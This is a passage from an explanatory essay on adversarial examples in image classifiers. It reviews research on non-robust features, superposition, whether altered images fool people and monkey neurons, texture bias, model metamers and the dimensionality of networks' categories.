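The standard alterations therefore behave like the contents of an ordinary photograph, which remain recognisable when someone tilts it, while most of the non-transferring ones depend on an exact arrangement of pixels. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the training experiments, new networks trained on standard adversarial examples scored 62.0% in the random-label version and 33.4% in the fixed-rule version. Those trained on non-transferring examples scored 11.3% and 7.8%, close to guessing.

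To find out how common faults are, the researchers trained four more copies of the attacked network from different starting weights and measured how much each alteration changed the copies' average output. A score near 0 means the copies hardly responded, and a score of 1 means they responded as strongly as to a real change of class. When the attack could change each colour value by one step, 64.3% of the successful alterations scored below 0.1. The share fell to 39.6% at three steps, 14.5% at five and 0.2% at eight. Faults seem to need smaller alterations, but attacks allowed larger ones mostly find real features.

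The panda's alteration was also one step per colour value, but that is weak evidence of a fault. GoogLeNet's input has about fifty times as many colour values as a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072, so one-step changes can add up to much more in the panda photograph. A better test would be to rotate the altered photograph slightly or show it to other copies of GoogLeNet.

Faults and features also respond to different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that keeps the loss low even when the weights change a little, cut the share of low-scoring alterations at one step from 64.3% to 27.8%. But it did not make the features harder to reverse. Reversing them still took an average change of about three steps per colour value, compared with about 13 after adversarial training. Crawford and colleagues caution that faults and features probably lie on a spectrum. Their score also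 relies on copies of a network learning the same features, which may not happen with every design or dataset.

### Overlapping features

A third explanation concerns what happens inside the network, which the first two mostly leave out. It starts from the number of features a layer stores. A layer with 512 numbers has room for 512 directions at right angles to one another, and a vector can extend along one without extending along any other. If the layer stores more than 512 features, some of their directions must overlap, which researchers call superposition. This works because most features are absent from most images. A photograph of a panda has no wheels, sails or feathers, so few of the overlapping features are active at once.

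When one feature is active, every feature whose direction overlaps with it seems slightly active too. The size of this interference is the strength of the first feature multiplied by the overlap. Suppose that 100 features each overlap with the direction for "gibbon" by 0.1, and that an attacker raises each of them by 0.05. Each one moves the gibbon reading by 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, which is negligible. Together they move it by

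100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5

Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel, as with pixels in the linear explanation, and would typically shift the reading by about 0.05. A network can filter out interference this small by ignoring low readings. For example, if it subtracts 0.2 from the reading and replaces negative results with zero, the random shift disappears, but 0.3 of the attacker's shift remains.

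Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on toy networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. When features were active less often, the networks stored more of them and became easier to attack, except for one dip in vulnerability where pairs of features pointed in opposite directions. Adversarial training made the networks store fewer features per dimension, so in these toy networks superposition and robustness affected each other.

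Gorton and Lewis could test only one of these directions in ResNet18, a real image classifier, because there is no known way to directly change the amount of superposition in such a network. Superposition cannot be measured directly either, so they used sparse autoencoders, which break activation vectors down into features, and took better reconstruction of the vectors as a sign of less superposition. The more robust versions of ResNet18 gave better reconstructions. In the last group of layers, ordinary images activated about 126 of the autoencoder's features on average, while images altered by a strong attack activated about 351, which fits an attack that works through many features at once. They acknowledge that their indirect measures may miss part of what is going on, and that they cannot say how much of a real network's vulnerability comes from superposition.

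Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied these overlaps in vision transformers by forcing everything through a narrow layer just before the output. Each class then has a known direction in that layer, so the overlaps between classes can be used to predict an attack's side effects. For example, an attack that changed the network's answer from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". The correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when CIFAR-10's ten classes were squeezed into two dimensions, but 0.16 with ten dimensions.

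The second figure suggests that overlap between classes explains little about attacks on a network that has room for all the classes. However, a network can run out of room even without a narrow layer. A common training penalty on large weights reduced the number of dimensions that one vision transformer effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

Stevinson and colleagues also examined why attacks transfer between networks. In toy networks, they varied how often features occurred together in the training data. When the data allowed many arrangements of the features, each network arranged them differently and 5% of attacks transferred. When the data led every network to nearly the same arrangement, 98% transferred. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but not that it explains every network's vulnerability. They measured overlaps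 only in the final layer, where the features have known labels.

The superposition account competes with Ilyas and colleagues' account in explaining why the mislabeled-data experiment works. Gorton and Lewis think an attack activates a mixture of useful features that happen to interfere with the target. The second network could then learn something useful even if the photographs contain no single pattern that goes with "cat" and that people cannot see.

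But the two accounts can both be true. Elimadi (2026, *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*) gave toy networks 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, which represented non-robust features. Adversarial training made the networks drop exactly the 70 weak features, which left fewer to overlap. Ordinary training kept all 100 when features were rarely active. Because Elimadi defined "non-robust" as "weak", the result shows only that this is possible, and the explanation still needs to be tested on real networks.

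If superposition caused the panda error, GoogLeNet might have had an accurate internal feature for gibbons that the attack activated indirectly. The active feature would misrepresent the photograph, as Harding's misrepresentation criterion requires. The error would then be stronger evidence of a flaw in how the network stores its concept of a gibbon than of a flaw in the concept itself.

### Real properties or artefacts?

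Even if a non-robust feature predicts the label, it might not be a property of pandas or gibbons. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) connects this problem to a puzzle from Nelson Goodman. In the puzzle, "grue" means green before some future time t, or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far fits both "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue", yet we expect emeralds to stay green. We have to mention a time to define "grue", but someone who started with "grue" and "bleen" (blue before t, or green after it) would have to mention one to define "green", as grue before t and bleen afterwards. Goodman concluded that we prefer "green" only because we have always used it.

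Ilyas and colleagues' definition of a feature has a similar problem. Nakkiran points out that every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all ordinary images and differs only on altered ones, so any set of images has non-robust features under this definition. Ilyas and colleagues concede that the definition is too loose, but argue that their fixed-rule experiment rules out these artificial counterparts. An attack on one would change only its useless part, so the new network would learn the visible part with the wrong label and fail on ordinary photographs.

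W. V. Quine answered Goodman that evolution shaped our sense of similarity, so the features that seem natural to us are ones that helped our ancestors survive. Buckner accepts that this gives us some reason to trust "green", but it gives us no reason to distrust features that our ancestors never needed. Many birds have a fourth type of colour receptor and see real contrasts in one another's plumage that are invisible to most people. A network might likewise detect real patterns that we cannot.

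Buckner describes a third possibility besides real patterns and noise, the artefact. This is a regular pattern that arises from the interaction between an instrument and the world, such as a lens flare in a photograph. The Doppler effect is a similar case. A train's horn seems to fall in pitch as the train passes, although the horn's own pitch stays the same. A listener who took the change for a property of the horn would be wrong, but one who understands the effect can use it to work out the train's speed. Non-robust features could likewise be informative about the class but partly a product of how networks process images.

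Buckner suggests checking whether many different methods find the same feature, since an artefact of one method should not appear in the others. The transfer of adversarial errors between network designs is some evidence of this kind. It is weaker than it looks, because the designs have much in common and learn from the same photographs, so they could share the same artefact.

Another check is to change the conditions, as Mouton and colleagues did with medical images. They compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, which rely mainly on robust features. On normal tissue slides, the ordinary network scored 88.6% and the robust network 76.1%. On slides with blur, noise, altered contrast and similar changes, the ordinary network fell to 24.9%, while the robust network scored 45.8%. The networks trained only on non-robust features also did much worse on most of the altered sets,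 though they did well on the chest X-rays.

This shows that much of what these networks learned holds only for images made in a particular way. A doctor's concept of diseased tissue still applies when the slide is slightly out of focus. A network that depends on non-robust features may sort the original slides more accurately than a robust one, but its category is closer to "diseased tissue as it appears in this collection of images". The result does not settle whether the patterns are artefacts, because blurring an image can also erase a real but faint detail.

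## Can people be fooled by the same changes to an image?

Experiments since 2018 have found that image changes computed using a neural network can influence people's judgments too, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the size of the change and on how the network was trained. Researchers had hardly tested this before. The findings bear on the panda error, which seems to count against GoogLeNet partly because people don't make it. The usual reasoning is that people have the concept "panda", so a tiny change to the pixels cannot mislead them.

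### Brief glimpses

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, designed alterations that fooled ten ImageNet networks at once, because an alteration that fools many networks is more likely to fool another system. They also added a layer to the networks that blurred the parts of each picture away from its centre, as the eye does. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flashing patterns, and pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". The alterations moved each colour value by 32 steps out of 255, which people could see, but with enough time they generally still gave the original label.

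A visible alteration might cause mistakes simply by degrading the picture. To check this, the researchers also made versions of the pictures with the alteration turned upside down. The flipped alteration has the same strength and texture but no longer lines up with the picture, and it changed the answers of two other networks on fewer than 1.5% of images. Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on the adversarial pictures than on unaltered ones, and 22 were less accurate on the adversarial pictures than on the flipped versions. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an error rate 4 to 9 percentage points higher on the adversarial pictures than on the flipped versions, in what appears to be the same experiment.

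Even this control is imperfect, because the adversarial version may cover the details that distinguish a cat from a dog while the flipped version covers something less important. When people had unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, they still got 13.5% of the adversarial pictures wrong, compared with 8.9% of the flipped ones. Veerabadran and colleagues accept that hidden details may explain part of the effect.

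Better evidence comes from trials in which neither answer was right. For example, Elsayed and colleagues altered a picture of an airplane towards "dog" and asked people whether it showed a cat or a dog. If the change only hid parts of the airplane, it should not have favoured either animal. But people chose the targeted answer more than half the time for all three pairs tested: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage.

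### Guessing the machine's label

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people can work out which label a network gave to an adversarial image. Many of the images were patterns rather than altered photographs. A program had evolved these patterns until a network confidently labeled them, for example calling a round golden blob a "bagel". In most of the eight experiments, participants had to "think like a machine" and pick the network's label from a list. In the first experiment, 98% of participants chose the network's label over a random one more often than chance would predict. With 48 labels to choose from, 88% beat chance, as did 90% of another group who were asked only "What is this?"

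Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that these percentages count everyone who beat chance, however narrowly. With 48 images and 48 labels, guessing gives one match on average, so two matches were enough. By this measure, about 45% of blindfolded participants would "agree" with the network. Dujmović and colleagues reanalysed the data to find how often the average participant chose the network's label:

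| Images and choices | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved patterns, network's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Evolved patterns, network's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% |
| Evolved patterns, 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns like television static, eight images | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits, nine labels | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a small altered patch, two labels | 73.5% | 50% |
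| Altered 3D objects, two labels | 59.6% | 50% |

They also ran new experiments. In one, they replaced the random alternative labels with ones that fitted the image's visible features. For example, a glowing orange curve that the network had labeled "volcano" now came with the alternatives "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". People's agreement with the network fell from 49.8% to 28.5%, with chance at 25%. The researchers had picked the alternatives by eye to be tempting, so the lower figure reflects hard choices rather than typical ones. But the network had the same alternatives available and gave its own label more than 99% confidence. In another experiment, which used images that looked like static and were made by a standard attack, people did no better than chance at picking the network's label.

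People might also disagree with a network because its label is peculiar to that network. Dujmović and colleagues therefore used images that ten networks labeled confidently and almost always the same way. Two randomly chosen networks agreed on such an image more than 90% of the time, but a network and a person given the tempting alternatives agreed only about 10% of the time.

Dujmović and colleagues conclude that people mostly used superficial cues, such as colour and curvature, to narrow down the list. Zhou and Firestone had considered this explanation, but argued that people also noticed subtler features, because they tended to prefer the network's first choice, such as "bagel", to a similar second choice, such as "pretzel". Dujmović and colleagues reply that the network's second choice may not be the hardest alternative for people. Zhou and Firestone also point out that a classifier must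 always choose a label, so it cannot report that something resembles a bagel but doesn't appear to be one. The participants had to choose too, so picking "bagel" does not mean that they took the blob for a bagel. These experiments show that people and networks use some of the same cues, but give little evidence about whether they make the same mistakes.

Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the altered panda photograph, even with only two labels to choose from. They suggest the reason may be the limits of human eyesight rather than a difference in concepts, since the network receives exact pixel values and people do not. Dujmović and colleagues reply that changes to an object's colours or pose also cause networks to make mistakes, though people see these changes clearly and ignore them. Limited eyesight could therefore explain why the altered panda doesn't fool people,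 but not why these other changes don't.

### Small changes and unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues tested much smaller changes, of 2 to 16 steps per colour value, with no time limit. People rarely misname a single picture altered this slightly, so the researchers showed two altered versions of the same picture side by side and asked which looked more like, say, a cat. The original picture could not favour either answer, so even a weak influence from the alterations would show up. Nearly 400 people took part in each of the three main experiments.

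In the first test, researchers altered one copy of a cat picture to make networks more confident that it showed a cat, and another copy to make them less confident. People chose the first copy 53% to 55% of the time. However, the changes might simply have sharpened one picture and blurred the other.

The second experiment used a picture of something other than a cat. It compared two versions of the picture, one altered towards "cat" and one with the mirror image of that alteration. As in the earlier experiment, flipping the alteration preserved its strength and texture, but it no longer matched the picture. People preferred the unflipped version by 5 to 7 points. That version also looked more distorted, but a further test indicated that this was not why people chose it.

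The third experiment used two altered copies of each picture. One copy of a picture of an omelette, for example, was altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People were sometimes asked which copy was more like a cat, and sometimes which was more like a truck. If they had just preferred the sharper or more distorted copy, they would have chosen the same one both times. But their choices changed with the question, and again favoured the networks' answer by 5 to 7 points. The question is an odd one when neither copy shows a cat or a truck, and people may have understood it in different ways.

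With alterations of two steps per colour value, people in the third experiment chose the expected picture 52% of the time. A network that the researchers had not used to design the alterations chose it 85.3% of the time. The effect on people is reliable across hundreds of participants, but far too weak to make someone mistake an omelette for a cat.

### Alterations from a robust network

The effect is much larger when the alterations come from an adversarially trained network. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) compared an ordinary network with adversarially trained versions of the same design. They used each network to alter photographs, then showed the altered photographs to people for 200 milliseconds. Participants chose among nine categories: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect.

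The researchers limited the straight-line (ℓ2) size of each alteration, which for a change δ to n colour values is

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

When colour values run from 0 to 1 and images are the size GoogLeNet uses, the largest possible distance between two images is 388, and two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. A budget of 30 allows every colour value to change by about 20 steps out of 255, or fewer values to change by more. On the same scale, the change to the panda image measures about 1.5, the changes made by Veerabadran and colleagues about 3 to 24, and those made by Elsayed and colleagues about 49.

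At a budget of 30, alterations from a robust network led people to answer with something other than the original category about 90% of the time. When the researchers targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Alterations of the same size from the ordinary network had almost no effect. Blending in part of a real photograph from the target category did not work either, so the result depends on which pixels change, not just how much they change.

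Giving people more time made little difference, at least between 100 and 800 milliseconds. The method also worked on photographs from the internet and social media, with a success rate of 55%.

This is probably because a robust network relies less on non-robust features, so an attacker has to alter larger, more visible features that people also use, such as the shape of a beak or the texture of fur.

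### Are people mistaken about these pictures?

One objection to these experiments is that they show people notice what has been added to an image, not that they can be fooled. If an alteration adds a faint bird over a dog, a person who answers "bird" may be describing the new picture correctly. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) note in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* that with an ℓ2 budget above about 20, pasting in another object is enough to change people's answers.

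Elsayed and colleagues count an answer as wrong if it differs from the label people gave the original picture. This suits their experiment because people who had more time usually returned to the original label. It works less well when an edited picture still looks like a bird after a longer look. An edited picture may not show any real animal, so it is hard to determine the correct answer without asking people.

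Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found the same problem in a standard robustness test. Their best CIFAR-10 classifier, which was top of the leaderboard in April 2026, got 2,629 of 10,000 images wrong when attacks could change each colour value by up to eight steps. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then labelled those 2,629 images. The researchers judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the original object. For 39% of the 727, most of the human raters chose the same wrong class as the network.

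Without the 727 images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%. The researchers estimate that people would score about 90% on the full set, assuming people would correctly classify every image that the network did. The three raters were a small sample and, as members of the research team, not very independent, but the results suggest that some answers counted as errors in robustness scores are reasonable.

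People sometimes accept the new label a network gives a photograph, even after only a small alteration. *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) reported that people who saw whole adversarial photographs agreed with 22% of the network's new labels. Often the original photograph already contained the object named by the new label, as well as the one ImageNet had labeled.

A small change can also lead people to put an image in a different category while a network keeps its original answer. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed this with robust classifiers in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. Making a network ignore all changes below a certain size can therefore make it ignore some that change what people see.

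There is also evidence that alterations made with robust networks contain features that help people recognise real objects. *L-WISE* (2024) trained people to sort unfamiliar images, using a robust network to strengthen features of the correct category in the training pictures. The learners became more accurate on unaltered test pictures. The method also showed them easier pictures first, so the alterations may explain only part of the improvement.

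The objection is therefore right about many of the larger alterations, but it applies to robust networks as well as people. If "bird" is a reasonable answer to the altered picture, switching from "dog" to "bird" is not evidence that either a person or a robust network lacks the concept "dog".

### Neurons in monkeys

Experiments on monkeys show that small changes to an image can strongly affect brain cells even when the image looks almost the same to people. Guo and colleagues recorded from the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the monkey's visual system for recognising objects. They fitted a robust network to the responses at 21 recording sites, used it to design changes to images, showed the changed images to the monkey and refitted the network to the new responses. They repeated this over six days, and the changes became more effective as the network improved.

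The sites were about ten times less sensitive to alterations of the same size than units near the output of an ordinary network, but slightly more sensitive than units in two robust networks. A site's apparent preference for a category was easy to override. On average, alterations with an ℓ2 budget of about 4 made a site respond as strongly to a picture from its least preferred category as to one from its favourite. A budget of 10 produced an even stronger response, although the picture usually did not come to look like the favourite category.

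Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues found that such changes can also be selective (*Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, 2025). In three monkeys, they used a network to design nearly imperceptible changes that raised activity at one chosen neural site while leaving its neighbours mostly unaffected. In one example, a site that normally fired 54 to 294 times a second averaged 514. The network correctly predicted which patterns of activity would be easier to produce, but overestimated how strong the effects would be.

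These results do not show that the monkeys saw a different object. Guo and colleagues suggest that recognition may be less robust than it seems, or that the brain may correct errors by combining signals from many cells or through later processing. Recognition could therefore stay stable in a brain, and perhaps in a network, even when one part responds unstably.

### Differences in degree and in kind

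People and robust networks differ partly in degree. In the nine-category experiment, alterations had to be about twice as large to change people's answers as often as they changed a robust network's. The same alterations tended to move both towards the same category. But people and the network could agree in this way while sharing only some of the features they use, and Reznik and colleagues found that people and robust classifiers still draw category boundaries differently.

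People differ much more from ordinary networks, and this difference looks more like one of kind. Small changes to an image that reliably change an ordinary network's label barely affect people's labels, and larger changes do not make the two respond alike. Still, people and ordinary networks seem to rely on partly overlapping features, since people in the side-by-side experiments responded slightly to some of the same patterns. People may detect these patterns but give them very little weight compared with an animal's overall shape.

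People also differ in how they classify the same image. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) used networks to make images near the boundary between two categories, where people's answers vary. After the researchers tuned the networks to individual participants, the share of choices in the intended direction rose by about 12%.

All of these comparisons favour people in one respect, because an attacker can calculate exactly how each pixel affects a network but not how it affects a human brain. Researchers have to design the alterations they show to people on an imperfect substitute for the brain, so the results are only a lower limit on how easily people can be fooled. No experiment here has made people confidently rename an object after a change as small as the panda's, but nobody has been able to attack a person the way Goodfellow and colleagues attacked GoogLeNet.

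## Do a network's categories have the same boundaries as ours?

A network's category can be too narrow or too wide. The altered panda photograph shows both errors, since it fell outside GoogLeNet's "panda" category and inside its "gibbon" category. But an adversarial example tests the boundary only close to an ordinary photograph. To find out how far a category extends, researchers have to try stranger images, such as an animal with the wrong skin or a pattern unlike any photograph.

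### A cat with elephant skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) gave a photograph of a cat the texture of elephant skin. (A CNN, or convolutional neural network, such as GoogLeNet, slides filters across an image.) People still see a cat, but ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, assigned 63.9% probability to "Indian elephant" and nearly all the rest to "indri", a kind of lemur, and "black swan".

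The researchers made 1,280 images, each combining the shape of one everyday category with the texture of another. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on one of 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 31.2% for GoogLeNet and 22.1% for ResNet-50.

One likely reason is that ImageNet doesn't require a network to learn whole shapes. A classifier that could only add up evidence from patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right label among its top five for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs. Geirhos and colleagues redrew the ImageNet photographs in the styles of random paintings, which removed the usual textures. The patch classifier scored only 10.0% on these, even after training on them. ResNet-50's design does allow it to learn shapes, since it chose the shape in 81% of the conflict images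 after training on the redrawn photographs.

Larger networks have come closer to people without this special training. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports a network that chose the shape 87% of the time. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found a marked shift towards shape in networks trained with the help of text. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) shows that when a model answers questions about pictures, asking for the "shape" or the "texture" changes which one it names, with little effect on its accuracy. Such a model can evidently detect both, so its answer to a single question doesn't reliably show where its categories end.

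A network with a higher shape score doesn't necessarily make more human-like mistakes. In *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021), extra training made a ResNet classify images by shape more often, but made its pattern of errors less like people's.

### Was it really texture?

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) identifies three problems with the tests that use conflict images. The "textures" often included colours and pieces of outline. They also filled the background, so a network that adds up evidence from the whole picture received more evidence for the texture than for the shape. The buttons that people clicked showed silhouettes of the categories, which may have made them more likely to choose the shape.

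Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time instead of putting two in conflict. They cut photographs into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the tiles, which destroys the overall shape. Shuffling a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up smaller shapes, such as an eye or a wheel. In other images, they smoothed away fine texture with a filter or removed the colour. Twenty people and a range of networks then sorted the altered images into 16 categories. The table shows how much of their original accuracy the people and networks kept.

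| Viewer | 3 by 3 shuffle | 6 by 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP, trained to match images with captions | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy from breaking up the small shapes than from removing the texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relied mainly on local shape. CLIP's results were close to people's in every column.

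The columns are hard to compare, though, because the manipulations removed different amounts of each cue. By the researchers' own measures, smoothing left about half of the texture in place, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling also adds false edges where the tiles meet. The rows are safer to compare because people and networks saw the same images. The basic ResNet-50 depended more than people did on every cue.

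Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise how Geirhos and colleagues scored the answers. A network that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one that names them in 80% and 20%. This matters because standard networks, when free to use any ImageNet label, named the shape in only 4% of the conflict images and the texture in 21%. People also struggled with the textures. Their agreement was 0.29 for textures and 0.73 for shapes, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

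Kim and colleagues made cleaner images that show either a shape or a texture, using categories with a distinctive shape, such as hourglasses, or a distinctive texture, such as strawberries. On these images, ResNet-50's preference for texture fell from 0.77 to 0.49, almost exactly balanced between shape and texture. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing background texture raised ordinary networks' shape scores about as much as training on redrawn photographs did.

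These studies make it doubtful that networks generally prefer texture, but they address a slightly different question from the original one. A network may recognise cats from shape or texture alone and still classify by texture when the two conflict. Whether a cat with elephant skin counts as a cat is a question about the category's boundary, and only images with such a conflict can test it. On those images, the older networks did differ from people, though the size of the difference depends partly on how the researchers made the images.

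### Different images, same activations

Conflict images test cues that researchers have already thought of. Another method starts from the network and looks for changes to the input that don't affect its response. It uses an idea from colour vision research, where metamers are physically different lights that look the same. A mixture of red and green light can match a pure yellow because both have the same effect on the eye's receptors.

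Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for networks. They chose a photograph x and one layer of a network, and recorded the activation vector h(x). They then took an image of random noise, x′, and used gradients to change its pixels step by step so as to reduce

‖h(x′) − h(x)‖ / ‖h(x)‖

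which is the distance between the two activation vectors relative to the size of the first. In the networks they studied, each layer works only from the output of earlier ones, so a match at the chosen layer carries through to the final answer. The researchers kept an image only if its activations matched the photograph's far better than those of two random photographs match each other, and only if the network gave both the same label.

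If the network ignored only what people ignore when they recognise objects, people should be able to recognise its metamers. About twenty people in each experiment sorted photographs and metamers into 16 categories. They could recognise metamers from early layers, which look much like the original photographs. Their accuracy fell from layer to layer and was close to chance by the last ones, where many of the metamers look like noise. This happened with all ten standard networks tested, including five trained on especially large datasets. Speech-recognition networks gave a similar result, with metamers that sounded like noise.

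At a late layer, then, the network no longer has the information to distinguish a photograph of a dog from this particular noise. Metamers show that a network can treat images as the same when people see them as different, which is the reverse of what adversarial examples show.

Metamers from networks trained on Geirhos and colleagues' redrawn photographs were just as hard to recognise, so texture doesn't explain the result. The labels used in training don't explain it either, because metamers from networks that learned without labels were also hard to recognise. Adversarial training made metamers considerably more recognisable, though people still failed to recognise many of those from late layers. However, among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not have significantly more recognisable metamers.

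Other networks usually could not recognise a standard network's metamers either. Across all the layers and networks, the metamers that were hard for people to recognise were also hard for other networks. Much of what a network ignores therefore seems specific to that network and not the result of the task or the training photographs alone.

So each person might also have private metamers, which nobody can find without access to that person's brain. Feather and colleagues doubt that this explains the gap, because changes to a network's training or design removed many of the metamers peculiar to it. This result shows that a recognition system can have fewer such metamers, but not how many a human brain has.

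### How many dimensions does "cat" have?

A metamer is a single image in a network's category. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tried to measure the whole category. For a class c, they consider every possible image to which the network gives that class with high confidence:

{ x : p(c | x) > 0.9 }

They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for the class. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 colour values, so for them the set is a region in a 3,072-dimensional space.

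The region contains too many images to list, so the researchers drew samples. They started with random noise and used gradients to change the colour values step by step, within their permitted range, until the probability of "cat" passed 0.9. They then repeated this with new noise.

To measure the dimension of the samples, they found the directions along which the images vary and the amount of variance along each, λ₁, λ₂ and so on. The participation ratio is

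(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If images vary in three directions, with a variance of 1 in each, the ratio is 3² / 3 = 3. If the variances are 4, 1 and 1, the ratio is 6² / 18 = 2, because most of the variation is in one direction. If all the variation is in one direction, the ratio is 1.

A second method estimates dimension from the ratio of each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours. Along a line, the second neighbour is typically about twice as far away as the first. In 20 dimensions it is typically only 3.5% farther, and in 500 dimensions only 0.14% farther. With limited samples, this method underestimates large dimensions.

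For an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural photographs of one class. The neighbour method gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. On ImageNet, with a confidence threshold of 0.8, ResNet-50's categories had more than 130,000 dimensions out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs.

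Salvatore and colleagues think this explains why adversarial examples exist. If a category reaches into nearly every part of the space, every image is close to it. They worked this out for a simple case, in which the category is an ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D. The average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. The first term shrinks as the category gains dimensions. With D = 3,072 and a radius chosen to suit the real classifier, the squared distance fell from about 500 for a category with few dimensions to about 50 for one with all of them. Two random images are about 512 apart on the same measure.

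Among 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the more robust ones had categories that had fewer dimensions and lay farther from random images. But adversarial training could cause both the greater robustness and the lower dimension, so the correlation does not establish that high dimension causes the errors. The most robust networks still had participation ratios of about 250. Samples from their categories mostly looked like noise, except for a few from the categories with the fewest dimensions. In one network, samples of a deer, a dog and a horse were recognisable, and their categories had participation ratios of 80, 133 and 140.

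### Is the comparison with people fair?

The figure of 10 to 20 comes from natural photographs, whereas people would also accept drawings, cartoons and very grainy pictures as cats, so it does not measure the human category. Strictly, the set of images that people accept as cats has all 3,072 dimensions, because people still see a cat after an imperceptible change to any colour value.

A rough calculation shows how much the choice of images matters. Suppose photographs of cats vary equally in 10 directions, and we add noise spread evenly over all 3,072 directions. If the noise has as much total variance as the photographs, the participation ratio rises from 10 to about 40. If it has ten times as much, the ratio is about 870. The figure for humans therefore depends on how much noise can be added before people stop recognizing a cat, which Salvatore and colleagues did not measure.

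The two sets of samples also have different origins. The network's samples start as noise, which varies equally in every direction, and need to change only very slightly before an ordinary network is confident. They are still almost entirely noise at the end, so we would expect a ratio near 3,072. An equivalent test of people would start with noise and change it until a person was sure of seeing a cat, and the final images would also contain a great deal of noise.

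A region can also have a high dimension and still be small, since even a tiny ball can extend in every direction. The figures therefore do not measure what share of all possible images the network would call a cat.

A test on CLIP makes it even less clear what the numbers mean. CLIP turns an image and a text into two vectors and scores how well their directions match. Photographs of cats typically score about 0.3 with "an image of a cat", and random noise scores about 0.25. Salvatore and colleagues changed noise images until they scored at least 0.6 with a given prompt. The resulting set of images had more than 135,000 dimensions for "a photo of a bedroom" and about as many for the meaningless prompt "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg".

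CLIP was not restricted to a fixed list of labels, so the lack of a "none of these" option cannot explain the result. But we learn little about CLIP's concept of a bedroom from a property that "bedroom" shares with gibberish. The property seems to reflect how easily small pixel changes can steer the network towards any vector. The threshold of 0.6 probably also excludes most real photographs of bedrooms, in which case the set of images above it is hardly CLIP's category of bedrooms.

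The samples are stronger evidence than the dimensions. They look like noise to people, but the classifier labels them cats with high confidence, so its category includes images that ours leaves out.

### Making robust classifiers disagree

Noise is an odd test for a classifier, because every image it was trained on belonged to a class. Reznik and colleagues instead tested the boundaries between real classes, using images that contain recognisable or nearly recognisable objects.

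They took four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers and paired them off in all six ways. For each pair they chose two classes, A and B, and searched for an image x that the first classifier would call A and the second B, by minimising

−log p₁(A | x) − log p₂(B | x)

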